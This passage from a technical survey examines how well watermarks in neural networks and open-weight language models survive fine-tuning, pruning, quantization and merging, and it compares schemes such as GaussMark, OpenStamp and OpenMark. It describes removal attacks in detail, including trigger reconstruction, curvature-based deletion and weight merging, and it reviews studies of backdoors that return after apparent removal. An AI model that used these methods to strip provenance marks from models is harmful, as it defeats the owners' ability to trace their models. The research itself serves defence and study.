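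It also assumes a mark of fixed size. If the owner could move the task's minimum out to x = 10 in a direction with c = 0.01, erasing the mark would raise the task's loss by ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5, yet 50 steps of a new task with its minimum at 0 would leave 95% of the mark. In theory, this gives the owner both kinds of protection. In a real network, the loss may not stay quadratic over such a long distance, and the attacker doesn't have to travel in a straight line. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) describes how curved paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks. The rise in loss along a straight line may therefore overstate what an attacker has to accept.

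The training method also matters. The example uses plain gradient descent, which moves slowly in flat directions because the gradient there is small. Adam, a common alternative, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it can move a weight with tiny gradients much faster.

Real networks have many flat directions. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) summarises measurements in which curvature is close to zero in most directions and far larger in a few, with the gradients lying mostly along those few. Flatness also lets some of a network's random starting values survive training.

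However, large models may not be at a minimum of the loss. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the curvature of the loss for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a sample of Wikipedia text, and finds large negative values in some directions. The loss curves downwards in those directions, so the model is not at a minimum on that text, and fine-tuning can move the weights a long way. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten iterations and one short text setting.

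### How much secrecy helps

The main way to resolve the dilemma is to keep the direction secret. An attacker who doesn't know it can only change the weights at random or train on ordinary data. In a network with 11 million weights, a random change of length 1 typically moves x by about 0.0003. Some formal proofs that a watermark can last also depend on a secret.

*Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough measure of how much keeping the trigger set secret protects a watermark. Gan and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 to label any image stamped with the word "TEST" as an airplane. Fine-tuning on clean images moved the weights by 14% of their total length, and by then the network mostly ignored the stamp while its ordinary accuracy was still high. They then moved the weights along the gradient of the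 loss on the stamped images, which only someone with the trigger set can calculate. Moving them just 3% brought the mark close to zero. Fine-tuning moved the weights nearly five times as far, but this ratio is approximate because 14% is where the fine-tuning happened to stop.

An attacker may not need to know the exact direction if they can discard most of the flat ones at once. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to remove memorised training data. A memorised item can have sharp curvature, but its steep directions differ from those of other items, so they look flat when the curvature is averaged over the whole dataset. In a few layers, Merullo and colleagues kept the directions with the highest average curvature and deleted the rest.

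One of their tests closely resembles a trigger set. They gave random labels to 10% of an image network's training pictures, and the network learned to reproduce 81.6% of those labels. After the edit, it reproduced only 3.5% of them, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, exact recitation of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of its original level, but arithmetic fell to 66–74%.

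Merullo and colleagues did not test their edit on a watermark, and a hundred trigger images are far fewer than a tenth of a training set. They also needed some memorised examples to choose which layers to edit. Still, the result suggests that hiding a mark among flat directions is risky, because an attacker who accepts some damage to the model might not have to find the mark to remove it.

The trigger is another weak point. Because networks generalise, one trained to respond to a particular pattern also responds to many similar patterns. An attacker can reconstruct one of these from the weights and train the network to ignore it. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such attack, Dehydra. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a "TEST" stamp from 100% to 4%, and that of Adi's abstract images to about 15%, while ordinary accuracy stayed above 92%.

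Qiu and colleagues train the network to respond only to the exact trigger pattern. During embedding, they add images with slightly noisy copies of the pattern and give these their correct labels. After Dehydra, the mark still worked on 98.7% of trigger images, against 2.7% for the same pattern without this extra training. The mark also survived fine-tuning of all layers at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01, and weakened only at settings that had already ruined ordinary accuracy. But the narrower trigger is more sensitive to input noise. Random noise that cut ordinary accuracy from 93% to 63% cut the mark's success rate from 100% to 15%.

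### Training the mark to hold nearby

Gan and colleagues concluded from their measurements that a marked network has many unmarked neighbours that work just as well, and that removal attacks succeed by finding one. Their remedy was to train the mark to hold throughout the neighbourhood. Write θ for the weights, D_c for the clean images, D_w for the trigger images and δ for a change to the weights. Training then minimises

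L(θ, D_c) + α · max L(θ + δ, D_w), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖

The maximum occurs at the neighbour in which the mark is weakest. Finding this neighbour exactly is impractical, so at each training step Gan and colleagues move the weights by 2% of their length (ε = 0.02) in the direction that most damages the mark. They then calculate the gradient that would repair the mark from there and apply it to the original weights. In terms of the example, this does not change the curvature but widens the range of x over which the owner's test still passes.

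The method failed at first because of batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch. The owner strengthened the mark on batches of trigger images, but an attacker fine-tunes on clean images, which have different averages. Gan and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the trigger images with the average and spread of a clean batch. With the "TEST" stamp, 58% of the mark survived fine-tuning without the fix and 97% with it.

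They then ran six removal attacks, giving the attacker a fifth of the original training data. The fine-tuning attack lasted 30 epochs and started at a learning rate of 0.05. The ImageNet tests used a subset of 100 classes.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary embedding: mark after fine-tuning | Gan's method: mark after fine-tuning | Ordinary embedding: average fall over six attacks | Gan's method: average fall over six attacks |
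|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "TEST" stamp | 56.8% | 96.6% | 59 points | 10 points |
| CIFAR-10, added noise | 28.4% | 66.5% | 86 points | 46 points |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 18.8% | 96.2% | 76 points | 6 points |
| ImageNet, "TEST" stamp | 22.2% | 57.6% | 78 points | 39 points |
| ImageNet, added noise | 9.5% | 33.8% | 88 points | 65 points |
| ImageNet, house numbers | 47.4% | 94.0% | 51 points | 7 points |

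The method lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by one to three points on ImageNet. Photographs of house numbers, which have nothing to do with either task, were the most reliable trigger. Gan and colleagues explain that one of the attacks reconstructs a pattern, and unrelated photographs have no common pattern to reconstruct. Against the noise trigger, the same attack left only 3% of the mark on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet.

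Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence protects the watermark only against weight changes up to a certain distance, whereas a real attacker can move the weights any distance as long as the network stays accurate. Preserving the watermark under changes within that distance is therefore necessary to resist removal but does not guarantee it.

Earlier claims that watermarks survive fine-tuning were so optimistic partly because many schemes had been tested only at small learning rates. In the one-direction example with c = 1, 50 steps leave 0.5% of the mark at a learning rate of 0.1, but 95% at 0.001. When Gan and colleagues re-tested a trigger-set scheme called ROSE, its mark stood at 97.5% after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00001, 77.5% at 0.001, 42.5% at 0.01 and 10% at 0.02. Their own mark was still at 99% at 0.02.

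Yao and colleagues report that every bit of the NeuralMark watermark survived up to 100 epochs of fine-tuning, so a watermark in the weights can outlast a lot of ordinary training. But they fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001, and their overwriting attacks started to damage the watermark only at higher rates, so fine-tuning at higher rates might damage it too.

### Five schemes compared

Ngo and colleagues compared Gan's method with four others, including Adi's. They set aside 200 CIFAR-10 images and made three trigger sets from them by adding noise, text, or small changes designed to fool a classifier. The fourth set was 200 house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They used 70% of the remaining CIFAR-10 training images for the original training and 30% for fine-tuning. They tested an 18-layer image network and a small vision transformer, but two of the methods ran only on the 18-layer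 network. Before fine-tuning, nearly all the watermarks scored at or close to 100%.

All five schemes lost trigger accuracy over 50 epochs of fine-tuning. None was consistently better than the others across triggers, labels and learning rates, though Gan's method kept its trigger accuracy well on the transformer at the lowest rate. ROWBACK, which uses altered images as triggers and spreads the mark across all the layers, usually lost the most. Accuracy on noise triggers swung up and down even at the lowest learning rate. Marks that gave every trigger image the same label usually lasted longer than marks with several labels, perhaps because the network had less to memorise.

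This result is much less favourable to Gan's method than the original paper's. Ngo and colleagues used far lower learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.001, but the two sets of rates are not comparable because they trained with Adam and Gan and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent. Ngo and colleagues also used the learning rate as a stand-in for how far the weights had moved. Without a measured distance, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning moved the weights out of the neighbourhood that Gan's method protects or erased the watermark inside it.

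### Restoring a faded mark

Ngo and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned networks for another 30 epochs on the original training images, without triggers, and in many cases the watermark came back. After fine-tuning at the lowest rate, marks based on noise, house-number and adversarially altered triggers returned at least partly under every scheme, and some noise marks returned to 100%. Recovery was clearest for house-number marks. On the 18-layer network, they returned after fine-tuning at any of the three rates, although accuracy swung widely after the two higher ones. Text marks recovered poorly and sometimes got worse, possibly because an image with text on it still looks much like an ordinary training image.

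The second version of the one-direction example can explain this. If the original training ended at a minimum that happened to include the mark, more training on the original data pulls the weights back there. Fifty steps on a new task reduce x from 1 to 0.005, and 50 steps on the original data bring it back to 0.995. The first version, with the task's minimum at 0, cannot explain the mark's return, since more training on clean data would only push x further from the mark.

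Ngo and colleagues offer a similar explanation in terms of basins, regions of weight space from which training leads to the same minimum. They projected the weights onto two dimensions and drew contours of the loss on the trigger images. In these plots, fine-tuning moves the weights away from the marked minimum. When retraining begins, their path usually turns sharply towards lower trigger loss. The plots cover only the 18-layer network at the lowest fine-tuning rate, and a two-dimensional projection of millions of dimensions is approximate. The contours don't fully match the measured loss at the earlier points on each path.

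Randomness in training may also help erase a watermark. The gradient varies from batch to batch, and Di Carlo and colleagues show that this noise tends to push the weights towards flatter regions. They started image networks partway along low-loss paths between two minima, where the curvature was higher than at the ends. Training moved the networks back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way, and did so faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. However, they had to confine training to the path, because the networks otherwise left it.

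Restoration did nothing for copies that an attacker had trained from scratch on the marked network's outputs. This fits the basin explanation, since the weights of those copies had never been in the original basin. Mixing original images into the fine-tuning data, to keep the weights from drifting, slowed the loss of some marks on the 18-layer network but didn't help the transformer, where some marks faded faster.

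Using restoration as evidence of ownership requires retraining the suspect network, so the owner needs its weights, a service that lets customers fine-tune it, or a neutral examiner with access. As a control, an unmarked network should go through the same retraining. The control matters most when all the triggers share one label, because a network that has never seen house numbers might put most of them in the same class by chance.

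### Erased or only hidden

If a faded watermark returns without any triggers, fine-tuning hid it from the owner's test but left a trace in the weights. Research on backdoors suggests the same. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and a trigger-set watermark is a backdoor that the owner uses for a legitimate purpose. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks from which standard methods had apparently removed a backdoor and trained them for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor quickly returned, with average success rates of about 82% and 85% in networks treated with two of the best removal methods. Networks that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same training.

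That control suggests another test for owners: train a suspect network on a few trigger images and see whether it learns them faster than unmarked networks do. The test would use up some of the secret triggers, and fast relearning would not be proof until many unmarked networks had failed to match it.

A careful attacker can remove the backdoor more thoroughly. When Min and colleagues cleaned networks using the true trigger with correct labels, the backdoor stayed at around 2% after the five epochs. To see why, they blended the weights of each cleaned network with those of the original. With the usual removal methods, the backdoor began to reappear when the original made up about half of the blend. With the true trigger, it reappeared only when the original's share passed 80%. The usual methods had left the weights too close to those of the backdoored network.

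Min and colleagues then designed a method that uses reconstructed triggers to push the weights further away. On CIFAR-10 it kept the backdoor's success rate below 5% on average after retraining and lowered accuracy by about two points. An attacker could use the same method to erase a watermark more thoroughly if they can reconstruct its triggers. Triggers that are unrelated photographs are difficult to reconstruct, and they also recovered most reliably in Ngo's tests.

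## How long watermarks last in open-weight language models

Trigger sets use inputs that a user's training data almost never contains, whereas a text watermark slightly biases nearly every word a language model writes. The owner can therefore test any ordinary passage the model writes, but fine-tuning on ordinary text also directly affects the watermark, and a few hundred steps can make it unreliable.

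### Putting the mark into the weights

In the distillation method of Gu and colleagues, training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the green-list teacher's probabilities p and the student's q at each position in a text, summed over all tokens w:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w))

If the teacher gives a green word a probability of 88% and a red word 12%, while the student still gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.33. It reaches zero when the student has copied the teacher's bias.

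GaussMark needs no training. As Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, describe it, the owner picks some of the model's weights and adds a small random number to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The list of random numbers ξ is the secret key. To test a text, the owner uses the original model to compute g, the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to the chosen weights. Adding ξ changes that log-probability by roughly ξ·g, so the marked model favours texts whose gradient points the same way as the noise. The test measures this agreement:

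ψ = ξ·g / (σ‖g‖)

For a text unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so a cut-off of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. Suppose a model has three weights, with σ = 0.02, noise ξ = (0.03, −0.01, 0.02) and gradient g = (2, −1, 2), which has length 3. Then ξ·g is 0.11 and ψ is 0.11/(0.02 × 3), or about 1.8. The text is flagged as watermarked at a 5% false-alarm rate but not at 1%, where the cut-off is 2.33.

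OpenStamp, by Bakshi and colleagues, adds an offset built from three matrices to the last layer. This layer receives the hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The first matrix maps the hidden state to a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. The second uses that position to choose among 254 green lists, usually blending several, and the third raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists. The green list therefore depends on the meaning of the passage, whereas in the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues it depends on the previous token.

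The OpenStamp test compares each token's probability under the marked and unmarked models. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and averages it over the text. A token with probability 0.30 under the marked model and 0.20 under the unmarked model has a log ratio of about 0.41. Unlike ψ, this average has no fixed distribution on unmarked text, so the owner has to set the cut-off from samples.

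A simpler scheme, called Unremovable after a theorem about it, adds a bias to the output layer that shifts each token's score by a fixed random amount. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has such a bias, so a user can simply delete the added bias.

### What happens after release

Gloaguen and colleagues put four of these watermarks into Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. They used distillation for two of them, the green-list watermark and KTH, which chooses tokens using a fixed secret sequence of random numbers. After each change to the model, they gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 100 news-like web pages and had it generate 200 more tokens per page. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, shown as a range where they tried several compression methods.

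| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Distilled KTH | GaussMark | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 77–78% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 76–89% | 91–97% | not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 68% | 93% |
| LoRA on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 47% | 96% | 95% |
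| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 66% | 51% |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 14% | 86% | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 48% | 24% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 29% | 23% |

With only 100 texts per entry, differences of less than about ten points could be chance, including the one between GaussMark's 29% in the last row and the distilled green list's 22%. The fall from 99% to 35% is far too large to be chance.

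That fall took little training. The 500 steps, each using 32 passages of 512 tokens, covered about 8 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, 250,000 times as many. The text also showed no sign of damage. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a separate language model predicts a text, fell from 6.6 to 5.7 for the distilled green-list model. The marks failed to last through even ordinary fine-tuning.

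A detection rate of 22% is too low for checking a single essay, but an owner who can query a model many times can still use it to identify the model. If the false-alarm rate is 5% and the texts are independent, an unmarked model would trigger the test on about 5 texts in 100, and the chance of 22 or more is about 4 in a billion. The owner would have to check the false-alarm rate carefully, because it varies with the source of the text. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a cut-off for 1% false alarms on human writing and found 1.28% on text from the unmarked version of their model and 0.82% on text from a different model. Even with variation of this size, the owner could still identify the model from many samples.

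Fine-tuning hurts a watermark's use in identifying text more than its use in identifying the model. A company may still recognise its own model behind somebody's website long after it can no longer recognise a page of the model's text found elsewhere.

### Why compression spares the mark and training erases it

Quantization and pruning are meant to make a model smaller while changing its behaviour as little as possible. Many of these methods explicitly minimise the difference between the original and compressed models' internal outputs. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that the watermark is part of the behaviour the methods preserve.

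Fine-tuning pulls the model's probabilities towards those of its new training data, which normally carries no watermark. In the earlier example, the marked model gives the green word a probability of 88%, but the green and red words are equally common in human writing. The model's average loss on human text is then about 1.12, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each word 50%, so gradient descent can lower the loss by removing the bias. The average gradient on the green word's score is the model's probability minus the true frequency, 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, so each step pushes that score down.

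In the one-direction example from the previous section, a text watermark fine-tuned on unwatermarked text is a mark in a curved direction, with the new task's minimum at the unmarked position. A trigger set can lie in a direction that the user's data hardly affects, but a text watermark can't do so for the kind of text the user trains on, because wherever that text could use either a green or a red word, it lacks the watermark's bias toward green, and training on it weakens that bias.

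Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama-3-8B on three kinds of text: ordinary text, text with the same watermark, and text generated with the watermark reversed so that red tokens dominated. Detection collapsed after training on ordinary text and fell substantially after training on the reversed watermark, but training on text with the same watermark preserved the watermark. The amount of training alone therefore cannot explain the loss, which depends on whether the new text contradicts the watermark.

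Gloaguen and colleagues tried to make the watermark last longer by choosing which weights would carry it. They distilled a green-list watermark into the model, fine-tuned it on web text until the mark faded, and noted which weights had moved further from their original values. They then started again, keeping the mark out of those weights. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was 69%, compared with 55% for the ordinary distilled mark. On web text it was 22% for both, because moving the mark to other weights did not help when the training text counteracted the bias itself.

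### Why the mark fades first where the user trains

Gloaguen and colleagues measured the mathematics results in the table on continuations of news text, where the marks seem to last fairly well, especially with LoRA. But someone who trains a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics. When they tested 200-token answers to school mathematics problems, none of the marks was durable. They note that earlier work, including the WAPITI scheme, had overlooked this test.

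Much of the difference comes from which contexts the gradient corrects. Training on mathematical solutions corrects the model's probabilities in the contexts where solutions occur. It affects news articles only through weights that both kinds of text use, and the training loss does not penalize the bias there. Web text also covers news, so training on it quickly erased the watermark in the news test.

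In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) distilled a green-list watermark into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using English, German, mathematics and code. They then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of data and tested detection in three domains after each. At a 1% false-positive rate, the watermark was initially detected in 99% of German texts. This fell to 14% after fine-tuning on German instructions, but only to 41% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 42% after fine-tuning on French.

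Mathematics followed the pattern less closely. Detection on mathematical answers fell from 96% to 21% after training on mathematics, 25% after German and 21% after French. Mathematical text probably has fewer places where two words would do equally well, so even a slight weakening of the watermark's bias may make it undetectable. This would also lower detection after training on mathematics, so the German results are better evidence that training removes the watermark from its own domain first.

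An owner who benchmarks a specialised model on general text can find a strong watermark even when it is undetectable in most of the model's actual output.

### Embedding the mark for longer

Perhaps the marks fade because owners embed them too briefly. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. They distilled the green-list watermark into a finished GPT-2 using either about 40 million tokens or about 9 billion. They also trained a GPT-2 from random weights on 9 billion tokens with the watermarked teacher, so that it never learned from unmarked probabilities. These are detection rates at 5% false alarms, on 1,000 texts each, after full fine-tuning:

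| How the mark was embedded | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Mathematics, 500 steps | Mathematics, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 40 million tokens | 87% | 73% | 89% | 66% |
| Finished model, 9 billion tokens | 97% | 84% | 98% | 91% |
| From random weights, 9 billion tokens | 97% | 79% | 99% | 96% |

Embedding the watermark with 225 times as many tokens made it last longer, but it still faded during fine-tuning on web text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection after 2,500 steps was 63% for the long embedding and 47% for the short one. Durability did not keep rising with longer embedding. In a further test, a model embedded for about 1.4 billion tokens was more durable than models embedded for longer, by up to ten percentage points at the same false-alarm rate, and the results then levelled off.

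The model trained from random weights kept its watermark better after fine-tuning on mathematics and slightly worse after fine-tuning on web text. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that it learned unmarked text as a feature of the new task, because its earlier training data contained none. If so, this would help preserve the watermark in general text but not in mathematical text.

The size of these gains in a larger model is hard to predict. After 2,500 training steps on web text, detection with even the short embedding was still 73% in GPT-2, compared with 22% in Llama-2-7B, so the watermark evidently fades at different rates in the two models. Distilling 9 billion tokens into a large model would also take a lot of compute.

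### OpenStamp after fine-tuning

Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked copies of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on web text with LoRA for 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. The fine-tuning included the last layer, which holds OpenStamp's watermark. Every watermark faded, but OpenStamp remained easier to detect than GaussMark, the distilled green list and the output bias. They present this as greater resistance to fine-tuning, but they do not measure how fast each watermark faded separately from how strong it was at the start.

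They then trained the models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, as a user might do to turn a base model into an assistant. For Llama-2-7B at 1% false alarms, the detection rates were:

| Watermark | News text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Output bias | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

After fine-tuning, OpenStamp's detection rate on Mistral-7B was 99.8% for news but only 45% for instruction answers. This again fits the explanation that fine-tuning removes the watermark first from the kind of text the model is tuned on. However, there is no detection rate for instruction answers before tuning, so part of the gap may exist because answers are harder to watermark.

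The test was also easier on OpenStamp and the output bias, because this LoRA run did not train the last layer. It trained only the attention and feed-forward layers, including the layer that held GaussMark's noise. Many users configure LoRA this way, so the result is realistic for them. But a user who trains every weight could change the marked last layer, and the 70% figure does not measure how much of the mark would then remain.

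Bakshi and colleagues also considered an attacker who discards the last layer. They replaced it with random weights, froze the rest of the model and trained the new layer on web text. The marked model's perplexity was 15.1 before the layer was replaced. It was 78,529 after 80 million tokens of retraining and still 352 after 800 million, which is far too high for usable text.

The reset test shows that discarding the layer is an expensive attack, but not that the mark is hard to remove. An attacker could keep the existing layer and train it gently, starting from a working model. The web-text fine-tuning above did this and weakened the mark. The reset test also measured only perplexity, so it doesn't establish whether the mark was gone. A better-funded attacker might get further with more training, since perplexity had fallen by a factor of more than 200 between the two measurements, and 800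 million tokens is a tiny share of what Llama 2's original training used.

### Slower decay or a stronger start

A watermark can stay detectable for longer because fine-tuning weakens it more slowly or because it started out stronger. Two watermarks can differ in initial strength even if both are detected nearly 100% of the time. Suppose test scores for unmarked text average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off for 1% false alarms is 2.33. Marked text averages 5 under one scheme and 8 under another, with the same standard deviation, so both are detected almost every time. If fine-tuning halves both averages, detection falls to 57% for the first and 95% for the second, although both watermarks weakened at the same rate.

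A different detection test can also make a watermark appear stronger. When Bakshi and colleagues applied their likelihood test to the same text from GaussMark models, the detection rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 74% to 92% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

MarkTune mainly makes the watermark stronger to begin with. The model's owner adds a small amount of GaussMark noise and then trains the model by reinforcement learning, which reinforces text that scores high on ψ, the GaussMark test score. A second term keeps the model close to human writing or to a stronger model, so that the text stays good as the watermark grows stronger. Zhao and colleagues don't keep the model close to its starting point, as is usual, because that would work against the watermark.

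On Llama-2-7B, MarkTune raised detection on news text from 71% to 98% at a 1% false-alarm rate, with almost no change in perplexity. When Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on web text with LoRA, MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than those of GaussMark and a distilled watermark. MarkTune's rate was still substantial after 1,500 steps, which they attribute to the strong initial signal.

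OpenMark, which Xue and colleagues first posted in October 2025, is also meant to slow the decay. A distilled student copies a fixed green-list rule imperfectly, but detection still tests for the original rule, so OpenMark trains a small extra network alongside the language model. The small network reads the previous ten words and assigns a watermark score to every possible next token, and the language model learns to favour tokens with high scores. Because the two train together, the rule shifts towards patterns that the language model can learn. The owner keeps the small network for detection.

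The second part of OpenMark prepares the mark for fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues generate text with the watermark reversed and compute the gradient that would teach it to the model. They take this as the direction most likely to erase the mark. Write L_sim for the loss on copying the watermark, L_anti for the loss on copying the reversed one, and u for the gradient of L_anti scaled to length 1. Training then minimises

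L_sim(θ) + β[L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − αu)]

The bracketed term measures how much easier the reversed watermark becomes after a step of length α towards it. Keeping this value small makes the model less sensitive to changes in that direction. Gan and colleagues use a similar idea for trigger sets, strengthening a mark at the nearby weights where it is weakest.

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B on mathematics and measured detection rates on general text at a 5% false-alarm rate. The last two columns of the table convert these detection rates into an estimated signal, the gap between the average scores of watermarked and unwatermarked text in standard deviations. The estimate is rough because it assumes both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

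| Steps of fine-tuning | OpenMark: detection | Distilled green list: detection | OpenMark: estimated signal | Distilled green list: estimated signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 300 | 70% | 48% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,500 | 37% | 23% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

By this estimate, OpenMark keeps about 33% of its signal after 1,500 fine-tuning steps, and the distilled watermark keeps about 27%. OpenMark therefore seems to start stronger and fade a little more slowly. Its lead depends on the fine-tuning data. After 1,500 steps on Alpaca, it had a detection rate of 16.9% at a 1% false-alarm rate, only about two percentage points above the best earlier method.

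Using more text to embed the watermark made a larger difference. When Xue and colleagues increased the amount from 32 million to 160 million tokens, the detection rate after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics rose from 29% to 72%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. But the model's text also became less natural, with its perplexity rising from 4.0 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model.

### Merging

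Users merge models to combine the models' abilities or to recover abilities lost during fine-tuning. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of two models, and a common variant, SLERP, interpolates between them along an arc.

Merging a marked model with its unmarked original dilutes the mark. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, detection of the distilled green list fell from 82% when the original made up 30% of the merge to 50% at half and 17% at 70%. These tests are harsher than most real merges, because the owner can keep the original private, and the models that users combine will then usually all descend from the marked release.

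Scharff and colleagues trained a watermark to withstand such dilution. At each step of distillation, they temporarily average the marked model θ with the unmarked original θ₀:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

Merge training draws the merge weight α at random between 0.1 and 1, then adjusts θ so that the merged model θ_M reproduces the watermarked teacher. Over many steps, θ learns to produce the right bias both by itself and when merged with the unmarked original. The method worked well for two other text watermarks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After an equal merge with the original, they were detected 88% and 87% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 7% and 2% under ordinary distillation. The gain was smaller for a green-list watermark on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, where detection rose from 27% to 45%.

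Their results on fine-tuned models show how specific this protection is. The table gives detection rates for the green-list mark on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a 1% false-alarm rate, with ordinary distillation first and merge training second. The last column is for an equal SLERP merge of the German and mathematics models.

| Text tested | Before fine-tuning | After German | After mathematics | After merging the two |
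|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.7% / 98.0% | 35.4% / 33.8% | 34.9% / 36.1% | 34.8% / 47.0% |
| German | 98.8% / 99.0% | 14.0% / 17.1% | 41.4% / 39.8% | 21.6% / 70.4% |
| Mathematics | 95.8% / 96.4% | 25.0% / 28.5% | 21.4% / 24.4% | 8.3% / 53.0% |

Merge training made almost no difference after fine-tuning alone. Yet when a user merged two fine-tuned models, the mark partly came back, and on every kind of text it was easier to detect than in either parent. A simple average suggests why. If mathematics training changes the marked weights θ by a, and German training changes them by b, then averaging the two models gives

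θ + ½a + ½b

Merging keeps the marked weights in full because both parent models share them, and it halves each harmful change. A mark trained to work at partial strength can benefit from this, but the ordinary distilled mark mostly did not.

Scharff and colleagues conclude that training against simulated changes reliably makes watermarks more durable. Their evidence supports this for merging, which happens once and has a known form. Fine-tuning is harder to simulate because the owner doesn't know what data the user will choose, and unmarked data keeps pushing against the watermark's bias for as long as training continues.

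### Larger models and reinforcement learning

All these durability tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and much of the evidence comes from Llama-2-7B. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model is 15 times as large as the largest model tested. Results differed between GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, so findings at one size may not hold at another, but two models of different designs are not enough to establish a trend.

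The fine-tuning was also supervised, meaning that the model learned to imitate a fixed set of texts. Gloaguen and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because it was much less common for open models at the time. In reinforcement learning, a watermarked model usually trains on text it has just generated, which carries the watermark. Xue and colleagues found that training on watermarked text preserved the mark, so reinforcement learning might erase it more slowly than imitating human writing does.

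Reinforcement learning could still weaken the mark, for instance if correct answers happen to need more red tokens. Many users also start with supervised training on unmarked examples, which would weaken the mark before reinforcement learning begins. A useful experiment would train one copy of a marked model with supervised learning and another with reinforcement learning, using the same problems and the same amount of training, and then test for the mark in their answers to new problems of that kind.

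## Tying the watermark to the model's accuracy

A stronger text watermark takes longer to fade when a user keeps training the model, but the user loses nothing when it does. Some designers therefore try to link the watermark to the model's ordinary abilities, so that removing it also damages the model.

### What the claim has to specify

An owner who wants a harmless watermark limits how much damage its removal can do. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) states the harmlessness requirement formally. Write M for the unmarked network, M_w for the marked one and n for the number of ordinary test inputs x. The requirement is

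1 − (1/n) Σ δ(M(x), M_w(x)) ≤ Δ

where δ is 1 if the two networks give the same answer and 0 if they don't. The left side is the share of inputs on which they disagree. If Δ is 0.01, they disagree on at most one input in a hundred, so their accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. An attacker who somehow arrived at M would lose no more than that.

If adding a watermark barely lowers a network's accuracy, then an unmarked network with about the same accuracy exists, so the watermark cannot guarantee that removal will reduce accuracy. At most, it can make such a network hard to reach. A testable version of the claim is that no attacker with a given budget can push the watermark below the owner's threshold without losing more than a given amount of accuracy on specified test data for a specified ability. The budget has to include repairing the network after the attack, because further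 training often restores the lost accuracy.

Whether removing the watermark counts as damaging the network can depend on which ability is tested and on what data. If removal leaves the network unable to recognize one class out of a hundred, overall accuracy falls by only about a percentage point, but the network is useless to anyone who needs that class. Someone who has retrained the network to read X-rays may not need any of the original hundred classes.

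### Entangled watermarks

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, argue that ordinary trigger sets are both harmless and easy to lose because the network learns them separately from its main task. They trained a network of 32 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits and to respond to a white square in the corner. Different neurons responded to the marked and unmarked digits, as if the network had split into two.

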